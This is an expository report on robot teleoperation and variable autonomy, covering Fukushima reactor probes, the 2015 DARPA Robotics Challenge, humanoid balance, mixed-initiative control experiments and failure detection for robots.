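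The radio stood in one of the pipes through the containment wall. After 21 flights, TEPCO reported that communication was poor on the side opposite this pipe and that fog limited visibility to about 3 metres. According to World Nuclear News' *Mini drones used to explore Fukushima 3 reactor*, each drone flew for about eight minutes. Such a drone cannot hover for long waiting for a signal, and one that lands inside the vessel would be very hard to recover. Operators who know where the signal is weak can avoid those places or move the radio before the next flight.

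In 2025 NICT, Japan's national institute for communications research, presented a model meant to warn a robot before its link fails. The model runs on the robot and uses its cameras and laser scanner to predict signal strength a few seconds ahead. With three seconds' warning, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second has 1.5 metres in which to stop before it loses contact with its operator. The team tested the model on a replica of the stairs in Unit 1.

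Poor radio reception also affects robots outside nuclear plants. *Lessons from the Field* (2026) describes a robot sent to an industrial emergency where steel-reinforced brick walls weakened the signal. The crew could not enter the building to set up a Wi-Fi network, so they had to rely on the basic video and controls available over the robot's own low-bandwidth radio. The paper recommends portable networks that crews can set up quickly, including relays carried by other robots, an idea close to the Quince rescue scheme.

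On 2 October 2026, TEPCO began a new investigation at Unit 2, where Quince got stuck, using a robotic arm that reaches into the containment vessel from outside (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026). The arm developed for this work is 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes, according to IRID (2026), a Japanese research body for decommissioning. Because one end stays outside, the crew does not depend on a radio signal through the wall or a loose cable trailing across the floor. If commands no longer reach the arm, stopping is a sensible first response as long as its joints can hold its weight. The crew would still have to get it back out through the opening, and one of the first scheduled jobs is to cut away old rails and cables that could obstruct it.

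## Humanoid robots at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2015

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched its Robotics Challenge in response to the Fukushima accident, according to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, 2023). Quince could climb stairs and take measurements, but the robots in this contest also had to open doors and use tools made for people, so most teams brought humanoids.

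Twenty-three teams competed in the finals in California on 5 and 6 June 2015, and 19 scored points, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*. Sixteen of the robots had to balance the whole time. The other seven had a stable posture for at least part of the run, such as kneeling on wheels.

### The course and the link

*The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the official account, lists eight tasks: driving a car, getting out of it, going through a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall with a power drill, doing a surprise task, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. The surprise task involved a lever on the first day and a plug on the second. Each task was worth one point, and a run lasted at most an hour.

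Having to send people onto the course to help a robot counted as a "reset". Boston Engineering (2022), which led the study of the teams' operators for DARPA, reports that a team lost ten minutes of its one-hour run when its robot fell.

DARPA wanted people without expert training to be able to supervise robots over poor connections. To discourage operators from steering continuously, it had the network company IWL degrade the link. IWL's *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals* describes two channels. A slow one stayed open throughout and carried commands and basic readings at up to 9,600 bits per second. A fast one carried pictures and laser scans from the robot at 300 megabits per second. Once the robot entered the "building", the fast channel opened for only one second at a time, between blackouts of up to 30 seconds. The blackouts became shorter during the run and ended after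 45 minutes.

The fast channel could carry as much data in one second as the slow one could in 31,250 seconds (nearly nine hours). Teams did not know when the fast channel would open. Some compressed a full set of images and scans enough to send it in a third of a second, and sent three sets a second so that at least one would arrive complete. Others sent small test packets until one got through, then used the slow channel to tell the robot to start sending.

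### Propose and approve

Most teams dealt with this link by dividing each task between the operator and the robot. For the valve, the work typically went like this:

1. The robot sends a picture and a laser scan, which the interface shows as a three-dimensional cloud of points.
2. The operator marks the valve with the mouse, or drags a virtual wheel onto the matching points.
3. The software works out how the hand should reach, grasp and turn the wheel, and shows the movement on a simulated robot.
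4. The operator looks at the movement from several angles, then corrects or approves it.
5. The robot carries it out and returns its joint angles over the slow channel, so the operator can compare the result with the plan.

At one level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer acts only if the person approves. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes an early template, a virtual wheel, from the 2013 trials of the DARPA Robotics Challenge. An operator aligned the virtual wheel with the laser scan, and NASA's humanoid Valkyrie turned the real valve. A template can contain the movements for using an object as well as its shape.

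An operator can approve a wrong action if the scene on the screen is inaccurate. Boston Engineering saw robots go through the whole motion of grasping a valve that was actually beside the hand, because the robot had moved since the last scan. Some teams reduced this risk by showing two simulated robots, one placed where the robot had been when the last picture arrived and one that followed the latest joint angles. The team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) turned the valve this way with very few new pictures. The method works only if the robot can track its own movement accurately and nothing around it moves.

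When a stored movement did not fit, operators could drag the simulated hand to a new position and let the software calculate the joint angles. As a last resort, they could set each joint angle themselves. For walking, their options ranged from setting a single waypoint to placing every footstep manually. All the teams that crossed the tilted cinder blocks adjusted individual footsteps, and they took 7 minutes 40 seconds on average.

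Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that operators across the teams wanted to switch quickly between levels of control. Their own team used direct teleoperation and simple grasp commands for the surprise tasks, which it could not script as closely as the other tasks.

### One team at the door

A team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University (WPI-CMU) used an Atlas, a two-legged robot built by Boston Dynamics, and described its work in *No Falls, No Resets* (Atkeson, Babu and colleagues). In a normal run, the software located the door and worked out which way it faced. The robot walked up to the door and turned the handle with one hand, while wrist cameras showed the operator whether the hand was still in place. It then pushed the door open with the other arm and stepped through sideways, because an Atlas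 sways a lot from side to side as it walks.

This worked four times out of five at the finals, including the rehearsal and a battery test. In the rehearsal, the cage around the robot's head caught on the door frame. The robot was about to lift a foot when its software detected an unexpected sideways force and stopped the walk, keeping both feet on the ground. The operator then freed the robot by manual control.

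Neither the operator nor the robot could easily have managed this alone. If the robot had lifted its foot, it would have been balancing on one leg while the door frame pushed it sideways. The software could detect the force within a fraction of a second but had no procedure for freeing the robot's head from the frame.

### Why a two-legged robot has no harmless stop

A standing humanoid behaves like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is at height z and moves a small distance to one side of the point where its feet press on the ground, gravity pulls it further in that direction. The horizontal acceleration is

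(g ÷ z) × (c − p),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, c is the position of the centre of mass and p is the centre of pressure under the feet. The robot keeps its balance by moving p, mainly with its ankles, but p cannot leave the area covered by and between its feet.

Engineers use the "capture point" to judge whether the robot can still come to rest without taking a step:

capture point = c + v × √(z ÷ g),

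where v is the horizontal speed of the centre of mass. If the capture point lies within the area of the feet, the robot can move its centre of pressure there and stop. If it lies outside, the robot must take a step or find another support to avoid falling.

For a centre of mass one metre high, √(z ÷ g) is 0.32 seconds, and multiplying this by the robot's speed gives the distance from the centre of mass to the capture point. WPI-CMU's robot normally took a 40-centimetre step every four seconds, an average of 0.1 metres per second, which puts the capture point about 3 centimetres ahead of the centre of mass. At 0.4 metres per second, which the robot had also reached reliably, the distance is 13 centimetres. The team chose the slow gait so that it could pause the walk at any point.

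If the balance software fails and the centre of pressure does not move, its distance from the capture point doubles every 0.22 seconds, so an error of 2 centimetres grows to 16 centimetres in two-thirds of a second. A test message took about 1.25 seconds to travel from an operator to a robot and back, so no operator could have balanced a robot remotely. Onboard software did this on all the Atlas robots.

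An emergency stop that cuts the power makes a humanoid fall. Locking every joint is also unsafe if the robot is mid-step. When WPI-CMU's software "froze" the robot while it was working with its hands, the software cancelled the planned movements and held the robot's pose but kept the balance controller running.

The software froze the robot when the capture point left a safe region inside the area of the feet. It corrected this point for outside forces, such as a wall pushing back when the robot pushes on it. A steady horizontal force F moves the point by F × z ÷ (m × g), where z is the height of the robot's centre of mass, m is its mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For example, a push of 50 newtons on a 150-kilogram robot with its centre of mass one metre up moves the point by 3.4 centimetres.

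On the second day, the robot's right forearm failed during the drilling task, jammed the drill into the wall and began to push the robot over backwards. The software froze the robot, and the operator moved it back to a safe posture. The team lost the point for the task but avoided a fall.

On the first day, the robot put one foot down across two cinder blocks. The operators themselves spotted the problem when a camera on the robot's knee showed that the foot was not in its planned position. They stopped the robot, worked out a way to continue and got it off the blocks without a fall.

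IHMC gave its operators an earlier warning. While the robot was using its hands, the interface beeped when the capture point was about 2 centimetres off, and beeped faster as the error grew. At 4 centimetres, the software stopped the arms and cleared the queued actions. IHMC told Atkeson and colleagues that the operators worried less about bumping into things, and that the robot walked faster but fell less often. The team had no comparison without the alarm, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

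The usual advice to halt when a robot's status is unclear needs changing for humanoid robots. The operator should stop the task but leave the balance controller on, and should plan the work so that the robot can pause with both feet firmly on the ground. A safe pause is not always possible. WPI-CMU and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) switched off automatic fall protection while their robots climbed out of the car, because it was too hard to work out a safe response there.

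### Falls, errors and operators

Boston Engineering compared robots that could use a stable posture with those that always had to balance:

| Measure | Robots with a stable posture | Robots that always balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts at the door | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Falls per attempt at moving around | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt at handling objects | 0% | 6.7% |
| Time to complete the valve task, relative to the average team | 50% | 122% |

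At these rates, and assuming independent attempts, a balancing robot that made five attempts at moving and five at handling objects would avoid falling in all ten about 41% of the time, compared with about 89% for a robot with a stable posture.

The teams also differed in skill and funding, so the robots' shape does not fully explain their results. Two of the seven robots with a stable posture scored no points, while one that relied on balance throughout scored all eight. CHIMP, a stable robot from Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue team, fell at the door but got up by itself and carried on without a reset. None of the two-legged robots that fell managed to get up.

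Atkeson and colleagues collected voluntary reports from the teams on what had gone wrong. All the top six teams had at least one major operator error that caused a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson's group found no sign that robots fell because they moved too fast, but hurrying caused trouble for the operators. The group had a stake in this question, since members of WPI-CMU had argued with their colleagues from CHIMP about whether CHIMP had gone too fast. But the other teams were reporting on themselves and had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes.

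*NimbRo Rescue* (2018) is a team's own account of one such error. On the team's second run, an operator triggered the wrong motion, and the interface had no safeguards against dangerous commands. The robot also got caught on a piece of debris, a situation the team had never practised. Freeing it took a lot of time, and its motors overheated. Better interface checks might have blocked the wrong motion, but the team blamed the entanglement on poor situation awareness.

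### Which interfaces helped

Teams that simulated a movement before carrying it out did better than those that did not. According to Boston Engineering, this was the only comparison of interface features that reached statistical significance. Well-trained teams that used simulation were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as those without it. Among teams with good technique, however, those that simulated first had more incidents, possibly because they got further into the course and attempted harder tasks.

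In *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) also link success to displays that combined several kinds of sensor data and let the operator change the viewpoint. This is harder to test because 19 of the 20 teams in the study used some combined display. The knee camera plausibly helped too. It showed operators something they had no other good way to see, and WPI-CMU's was the only Atlas that did not fall. But that robot also walked slowly and had fall-prediction software, so nobody can tell how much the camera contributed.

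Boston Engineering tried to predict each team's score from its interaction methods and training. Its predictions were right to within one point 71% of the time, compared with 45% for the teams' own predictions and 31% expected from random guesses. The method also accounted for each robot's stability, so its accuracy does not show that a good interface alone wins points.

Atkeson's group recommended an interface with as few choices as possible, ideally "a large green go button and a much larger red STOP button". This is hard to reconcile with their finding that operators wanted five levels of control. A designer could show the simple buttons first and keep the finer controls one step away. For a humanoid, the red button would have to freeze the task but leave the balance controller on.

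### Would more autonomy have prevented the failures?

Some observers thought the robots needed more autonomy. The Japanese press blamed a lack of autonomy for the disappointing results of Japan's teams. From the network centre, IWL noticed that the more successful robots tended to send the least data, and suggested that these robots were acting more independently.

The researchers who watched the operators disagreed. Boston Engineering found little correlation between autonomy and performance, even after looking at the teams' data use. Low data use is a poor measure of autonomy. IHMC, for example, needed few new pictures for the valve task because an operator had already placed the template. Every robot in the contest depended on operators to some degree, so the results cannot show how a fully autonomous robot would have performed.

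On the second day, CHIMP lost its communications link while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson's group point out that the robot could easily have stopped by itself, so a simple fallback behaviour would probably have prevented the crash. WPI-CMU also lost its link that day, for at least six minutes, but its robot was standing in front of the stairs, so the team lost only time.

In other cases, greater autonomy would not have solved the problem. A Japanese robot fell coming off the cinder blocks after misjudging the height of the ground by 4 centimetres. A robot that planned all its own steps would have relied on the same wrong measurement. The IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU teams all had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance, despite extensive testing. Additional autonomous software would also have needed testing and might have introduced more bugs.

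The cases of the door frame and the jammed drill support a narrower kind of autonomy, in which the robot reacts by itself when there is no time to ask the operator, then leaves the next decision to them. WPI-CMU similarly split the driving between software and operator. Operators could steer the car despite delayed images but struggled to control its speed by moving the robot's foot, so the team let the software hold a chosen speed while the operator steered. The robot drove reliably on both days.

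The operators were responsible for much of the good performance and many of the failures. They made errors even after months of practice, so the contest did not achieve DARPA's aim of letting people without expert training control the robots.

### What operators do when autonomy fails today

IHMC has kept using doors as a test. In 2014 and 2015, its operators relied on teleoperation and scripts. By 2026, its humanoid Alex could repeatedly go through doors fully automatically, according to Calvert, who has worked on the team since it was preparing for the contest.

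The software now tries to deal with many failures before the operator has to. It organises actions in a structure based on a "behaviour tree", which contains tests and alternatives as well as steps. For example, the robot might grasp the handle, check that the handle is in its hand, turn it and push. If the check fails, the robot grasps again. The program runs on the robot, so a poor link does not interrupt these retries.

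Automatic recovery can take much less time than a ten-minute penalty. Calvert cites a test in which CENTAURO, a robot with two arms and four wheeled legs, took 161 seconds to pick up and place an object normally and 203 seconds when it had to recover from a failure.

If the retries also fail, the operator can run the behaviour one step at a time, or change it while it is loaded on the robot, for example by moving the point where the hand grasps a handle or adding a check. This is still supervisory control, but the operator is now repairing the robot's program during the task. Calvert designed the system for experts, and larger changes take more time than operators have in most emergencies. The team developed Alex's first behaviour for a pull door between 20 and 24 January 2026, and built one for a push door from scratch on 22 February.

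Such repairs depend on a program that people can read and edit. Several newer robots open doors with a learned control policy, which generally has to be retrained to change how they do it. If one of these robots keeps missing the handle, its operator can adjust little on the spot, so someone has to steer the robot directly or go and help it.

Teleoperation is still part of humanoid robot systems. IHMC's team used it to explore a building in 2022 and 2023, and Calvert's user guide lists it as a prerequisite for the current software. The controls have improved since 2015. Darvish and colleagues describe humanoids that copy the movements of an operator who wears a motion-capture suit or an exoskeleton and sees the robot's view through a headset. The robot's controller still has to keep it upright, because a person's movements would not balance a machine with different limbs and weight.

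Calvert also suggests that what the operator's screen shows should depend on how reliable each part of the robot is. If the robot balances well, the screen may not need to show balance data. If it often fails to recognise objects, the operator needs to see in detail what it has detected. But an operator who has not been watching balance data may not know whether the robot is standing securely when another part fails, so a warning like IHMC's beep would still be useful.

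## Experiments on who may switch between autonomy and teleoperation

Operators at the DARPA Robotics Challenge wanted to switch quickly between levels of control. But the contest could not show who should decide when to switch, because every team had its own robot, interface and training. A group at the University of Birmingham in England studied this question in a series of experiments with one small wheeled robot.

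The robot had two levels of autonomy. In teleoperation, the operator drove it with a joypad. In autonomy, the operator clicked a destination on a map, and the robot planned a route and drove there. Under human-initiative control, only the operator could switch between the two. Under mixed-initiative control, the software could switch as well.

### Leaving the choice to the operator

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, first tested whether switching helps at all. Twenty-four people each drove a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back, once by teleoperation, once in autonomy and once with a button that let them switch between the two whenever they liked. One person's data were unusable.

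The researchers hindered both the robot and the operator. In one part of the maze, they added noise to the laser scanner's readings, which disrupted the robot's autonomous navigation. In another part, they gave the operator ten cards, each showing two shapes, and asked whether the shapes were the same object rotated or mirror images. Operators had to prioritize the cards and drive only if they could do both.

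| Control | Average time | Average collisions | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 429.6 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Autonomy | 483.9 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Human-initiative | 413.6 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which a higher score means a harder task.

Operators who could switch finished fastest and had as few collisions as those who used autonomy throughout. They were only 16 seconds (about 4%) faster than with teleoperation, so the drop in collisions matters more. Most collisions under teleoperation happened while people were trying to drive and answer the cards at the same time. Deciding when to switch took some effort, since people rated switching harder than autonomy, but many said they preferred switching because it was more fun.

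The maze suited switching because the scanner noise and the cards never came in the same place, so either the autonomy or the operator could always drive well. In a collapsed building, dust might obscure the view of both the laser scanner and the operator's camera at the same time.

Operators sometimes switched even when the driving was not going badly. Chiou's thesis, *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (2017), describes one operator who switched 37 times in a run, repeatedly taking over for a moment wherever he thought the robot was driving poorly, such as around sharp corners.

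### A switching rule for the software

A busy operator may forget to hand over driving to the robot, and an operator who has lost the link cannot. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) therefore introduces software that can switch between teleoperation and autonomy by itself.

The software needed to measure driving performance under both autonomy and teleoperation. It ran a second route planner, which the researchers called the expert. The expert used the map, the robot's position and the destination but ignored obstacles that were not on the map, so it gave the optimistic speed that an undisturbed robot could reach. The raw error, e, is the expert's speed minus the robot's actual speed.

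A robot often slows down for a moment without being in trouble, so the software smoothed the error over time:

E(t) = a × e(t) + (1 − a) × E(t−1)

Here E(t) is the new smoothed error and E(t−1) is the previous one. With a = 0.06, each update gives the latest error a weight of 6% and the previous smoothed error a weight of 94%. When E rose above 0.07 metres per second, the software switched control from teleoperation to autonomy or from autonomy to teleoperation.

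Suppose something blocks the robot and the raw error stays at 0.1 metres per second, the largest value the software could register. Starting from zero, the smoothed error after n updates is 0.1 × (1 − 0.94ⁿ). It reaches 0.046 after 10 updates, 0.069 after 19 and 0.071 after 20, so the software switches at the twentieth update. The time this takes depends on the update rate.

Under this rule, a robot that has stopped triggers a switch fairly quickly, but one that is always slightly slow, by 0.06 metres per second, never does, because its smoothed error approaches 0.06 without exceeding it. At a steady error of 0.08, the switch comes after 34 updates.

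To choose the two settings, the researchers replayed the human-initiative runs from 2016 through the rule. They looked for values that made the software switch at nearly the same moments as the operators had, penalizing every extra switch. This method assumes that the operators switched for good reasons. Some of them switched out of habit, so the settings may partly reflect that habit.

In a pilot test with a few people, the software switched control so often that it got in the way. It measured only speed towards the destination, so it could not distinguish bad driving from a sensible detour. When an operator backs out of a corner, for example, the error is large, and the software would hand control to the autonomous navigation mid-manoeuvre. In a tight gap that slows both the operator and the autonomous navigation, the error stays high after a switch and soon triggers another.

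### The fuzzy version

The researchers replaced the single threshold with fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to several categories. A smoothed error of 0.07, for example, counts as 25% "large" and 67% "medium". The software followed three rules:

- If the error is small or medium, leave control where it is.
- If the error is large and the robot is not reversing, switch.
- If the error is large and the robot is reversing, leave control where it is, because the driver is probably getting the robot out of trouble.

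The rule that applies most strongly takes effect. With the published category limits, "large" starts to outweigh "medium" at about 0.074 metres per second. For a robot standing still or driving forwards, the new rules therefore work much like a slightly higher threshold. The blocked robot in the example would trigger a switch after 22 updates instead of 20. The exception for reversing makes a bigger difference because it protects a manoeuvre that the old rule would have interrupted whenever it lasted long enough.

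After each switch, the software also restarted its error average and could not switch again for a couple of seconds.

### Mixed-initiative control in simulation

Sixteen of the 2016 participants came back seven months later and drove through the same maze under mixed-initiative control. They also tried robot-initiative control, in which only the software could switch modes. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with their earlier human-initiative runs.

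The average time fell from 418 seconds under human-initiative control to 374 under mixed-initiative control and 392 under robot-initiative control. The workload score fell from 44 to 33 under mixed-initiative control and 29 under robot-initiative control. The time people took to finish each set of cards also went down from 40 seconds to about 34, the same as when they had no robot to drive.

The experiment can't prove that the software is as good as these figures suggest. The researchers acknowledge that the human-initiative runs always came first, so people had more practice by the time they used the new software. Under mixed-initiative control, the software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run on average, and for four of the sixteen people it never switched.

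A safeguard may help even when it does not act. Most participants said they trusted the software to get the robot moving again if they neglected it, and this trust could have let them concentrate on the cards.

The robot-initiative runs are better evidence for the rule itself, because the operators could not correct its choices. The software switched about three times per run, and operators finished sooner than when they made every choice themselves. Practice may also explain some of this gain, but the result suggests that many of the operators' own switches were unnecessary.

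### Mixed-initiative control in a real building

The next experiment used a real robot on one floor of the university's computer science building. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the simulated experiment. Each participant used teleoperation, human-initiative control and mixed-initiative control, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not favour any one method.

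The operator sat out of sight of the robot and drove it to three search areas. Each contained a hazard sign and a stuffed animal, either a meerkat representing a living victim or a teddy bear representing a dead one. After leaving each area, the operator had to mark the victim, the hazard and the robot's path on a paper floor plan, much as rescue teams ask robot operators to do.

A box that was not on the map narrowed one doorway. Shiny surfaces disturbed the laser scanner, and weak Wi-Fi in one office delayed the commands and the pictures.

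| Control | Average time | Workload score | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 366.3 s | 38.9 | none |
| Human-initiative | 327.9 s | 25.9 | 9.1 |
| Mixed-initiative | 349.5 s | 29.9 | 15.1, of which 3.4 by the software |

Human-initiative control was clearly faster than teleoperation. Mixed-initiative control came between the two, but with only twelve people, its differences from both could have been chance. The experiment therefore does not show that mixed-initiative control is worse than human-initiative control, only that the large advantage from the simulation did not carry over to a less tidy setting.

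### The conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues think the main reason was a "conflict for control", in which the operator and the software kept taking control back from each other. It could develop like this:

1. The operator sets the middle of an office as the destination but then drives towards a hazard sign to read it.
2. The robot is no longer approaching the destination at the expert's speed, so the error grows.
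3. The software switches to autonomy, and the robot turns towards the middle of the room.
4. The operator, who has not finished reading the sign, switches back to teleoperation.
5. The pause after the switch runs out, the error grows again and the software takes over once more.

The same thing happened to people who were struggling to get past the box. Several participants said they generally trusted the software but felt it stopped them from driving freely. Others saw no need for it, since pressing the button themselves was easy.

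The number of switches fits this account. Under mixed-initiative control, operators switched modes about 11.7 times per run, 2.6 more than when only they could switch, so they may have been reversing most of the software's 3.4 switches. But the counts don't prove this, because operators had also switched about two more times per run in the simulation, where the software made only 1.3 switches.

People also took longer in runs where the software switched more often. Either the conflict slowed them down, or the software switched more often for people who were already slow.

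### Ways to settle the conflict

The Birmingham software already announced each switch. It played an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning, named the new mode in a synthetic voice and put a message on the screen. Announcements can prevent a mode error like the one with the Darmstadt gamepad, but not a disagreement, because an operator may know exactly what the software has done and still want control back.

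The software also had a hold period of a couple of seconds after each switch, during which it could not switch again. This was too short, since operators needed several seconds or more to finish what they were doing. A hold of 20 seconds would give an operator time to read a sign, but it would also leave the robot standing still for 20 seconds if someone called the operator away just after taking over.

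Counting the hold from the operator's last joypad command would be better than counting it from the switch. The software could then take over only from an operator who had stopped driving. It could not take over from an operator who was confidently steering the wrong way, but a warning could cover that case.

A designer can also give one side explicit authority over the other. Human-initiative and robot-initiative control are the extremes, and neither can produce this conflict. But an operator with sole authority cannot help a robot that has lost its link, and software with sole authority would keep taking control from an operator trying to look at the hazard sign. A compromise, which the Birmingham experiments did not test, would be a lock that keeps the robot in teleoperation until the operator releases it or the link fails.

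Chiou and colleagues consider context-aware software more promising. If it could detect that the operator had picked a new destination, it would stop measuring progress towards the old one. They also suggest letting the operator and the software negotiate, so that the operator could refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre and the software could insist in an emergency.

They also propose that the software give its reason for switching. A message such as "no progress towards the middle of the room" would show the operator that the software still had the old destination, and the operator could then correct the destination.

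### Robots that ask for help

The Birmingham software took control without requesting permission, whereas the robots in an earlier Carnegie Mellon University project could request that an operator take over. *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, by Sellner, Heger and colleagues, describes three robots that built a square frame from four beams and four connectors. One robot carried the cameras, the second, a crane, held each connector still, and the third pushed the beams in. Under "sliding autonomy", control of a task, or part of it, could move between the operator and the robots.

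The researchers split most tasks into acting and monitoring, and a different party could do each. If the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the operator pointed the camera while the software watched for the marker. When the robot pushed a beam into a connector, the operator could judge from the video whether the beam was in, because the last gap was about as small as the robot's measurement errors. This split leaves less room for conflict because each side has its own job.

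To decide whether to ask for help, the software compared how long the task would probably take if the robot or the operator made the next attempt. For the robot, the expected time is

p × S + (1 − p) × (F + N),

where p is its chance of success, S is the time a successful attempt takes, F is the time a failed one takes, and N is the expected time to finish the task after a failure.

Suppose the robot succeeds 75% of the time, with a successful attempt taking 60 seconds and a failed one 100 seconds, and the operator can always do the task in 120 seconds. If the robot goes first, the expected time is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (100 + 120) = 100 seconds, which is less than 120, so the robot should try. If it fails and its chance of success drops to 40%, the expected time with another attempt is 156 seconds, so it should ask the operator.

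The software kept separate records for each operator, so it requested help from skilled operators more often. The frequent requests annoyed one of them.

One weakness of the method was that an operator who tried to give a task back to the robot usually got it straight back, because the software repeated its calculation and reached the same answer. This was the reverse of the Birmingham conflict, in which the operator and the software both tried to take control. The researchers considered letting the operator refuse a task altogether or order the robot to make the next attempt.

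Two members of the project operated the system in the tests, because new operators were still three times slower than experts after 14 hours of training. With teleoperation alone, inserting a beam took an average of 729 seconds for one operator and 911 for the other. With any amount of autonomy, it took between 437 and 492 seconds. The robots succeeded 75% of the time on their own and 96% under teleoperation, and sliding autonomy generally came between the two. *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* (Heger and Singh, 2006) similarly reports that sliding autonomy was nearly as fast as full autonomy and nearly as reliable as teleoperation.

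In some runs the operators could step in whenever they liked, and in others only when the robots requested help. When limited to answering requests, one operator did no better than the robots alone. Sellner and colleagues explain that limiting operators to requests helps only if the robots detect their own failures.

### Catching up from a recording

An operator who answers a robot's call has usually been doing something else and must first find out what went wrong. The Carnegie Mellon group tested whether a recording of the last few seconds would help.

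Thirty-two people had to say which of seven kinds of error had made a robot ask for help while trying to insert a beam. In each trial, they saw either a still picture or a recorded clip of 5, 10 or 20 seconds. The picture or clip showed one camera view, that view with a computer drawing of the beam and connector, three camera views, or all of these together. Between trials, they played a video game to take their minds off the robots.

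Response time was measured from the start of the recording, and people could not answer until it ended. They still answered sooner with a 5- or 10-second clip than with a still picture, so seeing the movement saved more time than watching it took. A 20-second clip was too long to save any time. Extra camera views slowed people down, but the computer drawing did not slow them significantly.

However, longer clips and extra camera views made the answers more accurate. Accuracy was highest with 20-second clips in the group's journal article and with 10 seconds of three camera views in *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy* (Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues, 2006), but neither display was the fastest.

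How much to show the operator therefore depends on how much harm a wrong diagnosis could do. If acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes 60 seconds, 6 more seconds of viewing are worthwhile when they make that error at least 10 percentage points less likely. If a wrong diagnosis could send the robot down a staircase, the operator should see everything available.

The participants only had to name the error, not repair it. They were also new to the robots, and experienced operators might need less footage. A recording can show operators some of what they missed while out of the loop, but people tend to overestimate how well they notice changes in a short clip. Software could help by marking when its own measurements first went wrong.

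### How a robot can tell that it needs help

Even an excellent operator can do little for a robot that doesn't detect its own failures. Suppose a robot succeeds in 75% of its runs, and an operator can rescue 90% of the failing runs that the robot reports. The success rate rises to 97.5% if the robot reports every failure, but only to 84% if it reports 40% of them.

The simplest warning sign is a lack of progress. The Birmingham rule compared the robot's speed with an ideal speed, and the Carnegie Mellon software counted an attempt as failed if it took much longer than usual. Both measures can raise an alarm without identifying the fault, and they may raise it late.

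Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, combined five measures, which they compare to the vital signs that hospitals use to judge how ill a patient is:

- whether the robot is getting closer to its destination;
- sudden jolts that could tip it over;
- whether two separate estimates of its position are drifting apart;
- whether it is standing still or going faster than its top speed;
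- noise in the laser scanner.

Each measure gives a value from 0 to 1, the estimated probability that the robot is in trouble. Suppose a robot is stuck with its wheels spinning, so that the position estimate from the wheels drifts away from the other position estimate. The measure for this drift rises by 0.2 per second, reaching 0.8 after four seconds. The measure for standing still follows 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × (t − 2.5))), where t is the time in seconds, which gives 0.10 after one second and 0.90 after four. A brief stop therefore barely raises this measure, but high values on both measures after four seconds suggest that the wheels are spinning.

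The researchers combined the values into one "health" score and tested it on a Husky, a four-wheeled robot that had to cross a room by itself. In simulation, they added rough ground and scanner noise. On the real robot, they used obstacles, scanner noise and a loose, rubber-covered tile that made turning difficult. Lower average health went with longer completion times, with a rank correlation of −0.93 in simulation and −0.77 on the real robot, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

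This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the measures record slow movement directly, so a slow run was bound to get a low score.

The score also has a mathematical flaw. At each moment the software combines the measures into a single probability, p, and adds p × log p to the score. This term falls from zero at p = 0 to its lowest value at about p = 0.37, then rises back to zero at p = 1, so above 0.37 the score improves as the robot gets worse. The problem may have gone unnoticed because the measures rarely all go wrong together. A designer could avoid it by using p itself to decide when to call for help.

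The measures also have to suit the machine. *Design of a Health Monitoring System for a Planetary Exploration Rover* (2024) keeps the measure of progress towards the destination and adds changes in heading, forward acceleration and the voltage sent to the motors. A change in voltage could reveal that a wheel is working harder than the rover's movement would explain.

### False alarms and missed failures

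To choose an alarm threshold, a designer needs to know how often it would raise false alarms and how often it would miss real failures, and a correlation doesn't provide either rate. On the real Husky, health fell below −1.4 when the robot got stuck, and Ramesh and colleagues suggest that a simple threshold could then start a recovery routine or call the operator. But health also dipped when the robot only slowed down to plan a path around obstacles.

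Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms, because failures are usually rare. Suppose a robot fails in 5 out of 100 runs, and the detector misses 10% of the failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of the good runs. On average, it gives 4.5 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false. An operator may soon start ignoring all of them. With a higher alarm threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures, which may be acceptable for a tracked robot on a flat floor but not at the top of a staircase.

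Learned control policies, like those some newer humanoids use to open doors, are harder to monitor because they can turn camera images directly into movements, without a planned route or speed to compare them with. Developers can instead use other measurements from successful runs, such as how long each step takes or how much the policy's possible next movements differ from one another. They can then set an alarm limit that only 5% of those runs would have exceeded.

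This limits false alarms only while conditions resemble those of the recorded runs. In an unfamiliar building, a policy may behave unusually and still succeed, which can set off a false alarm. The method also puts no limit on missed failures, because the recorded runs contain no failures. To estimate the miss rate, developers have to collect many failures. If a detector catches 18 of 20, its measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

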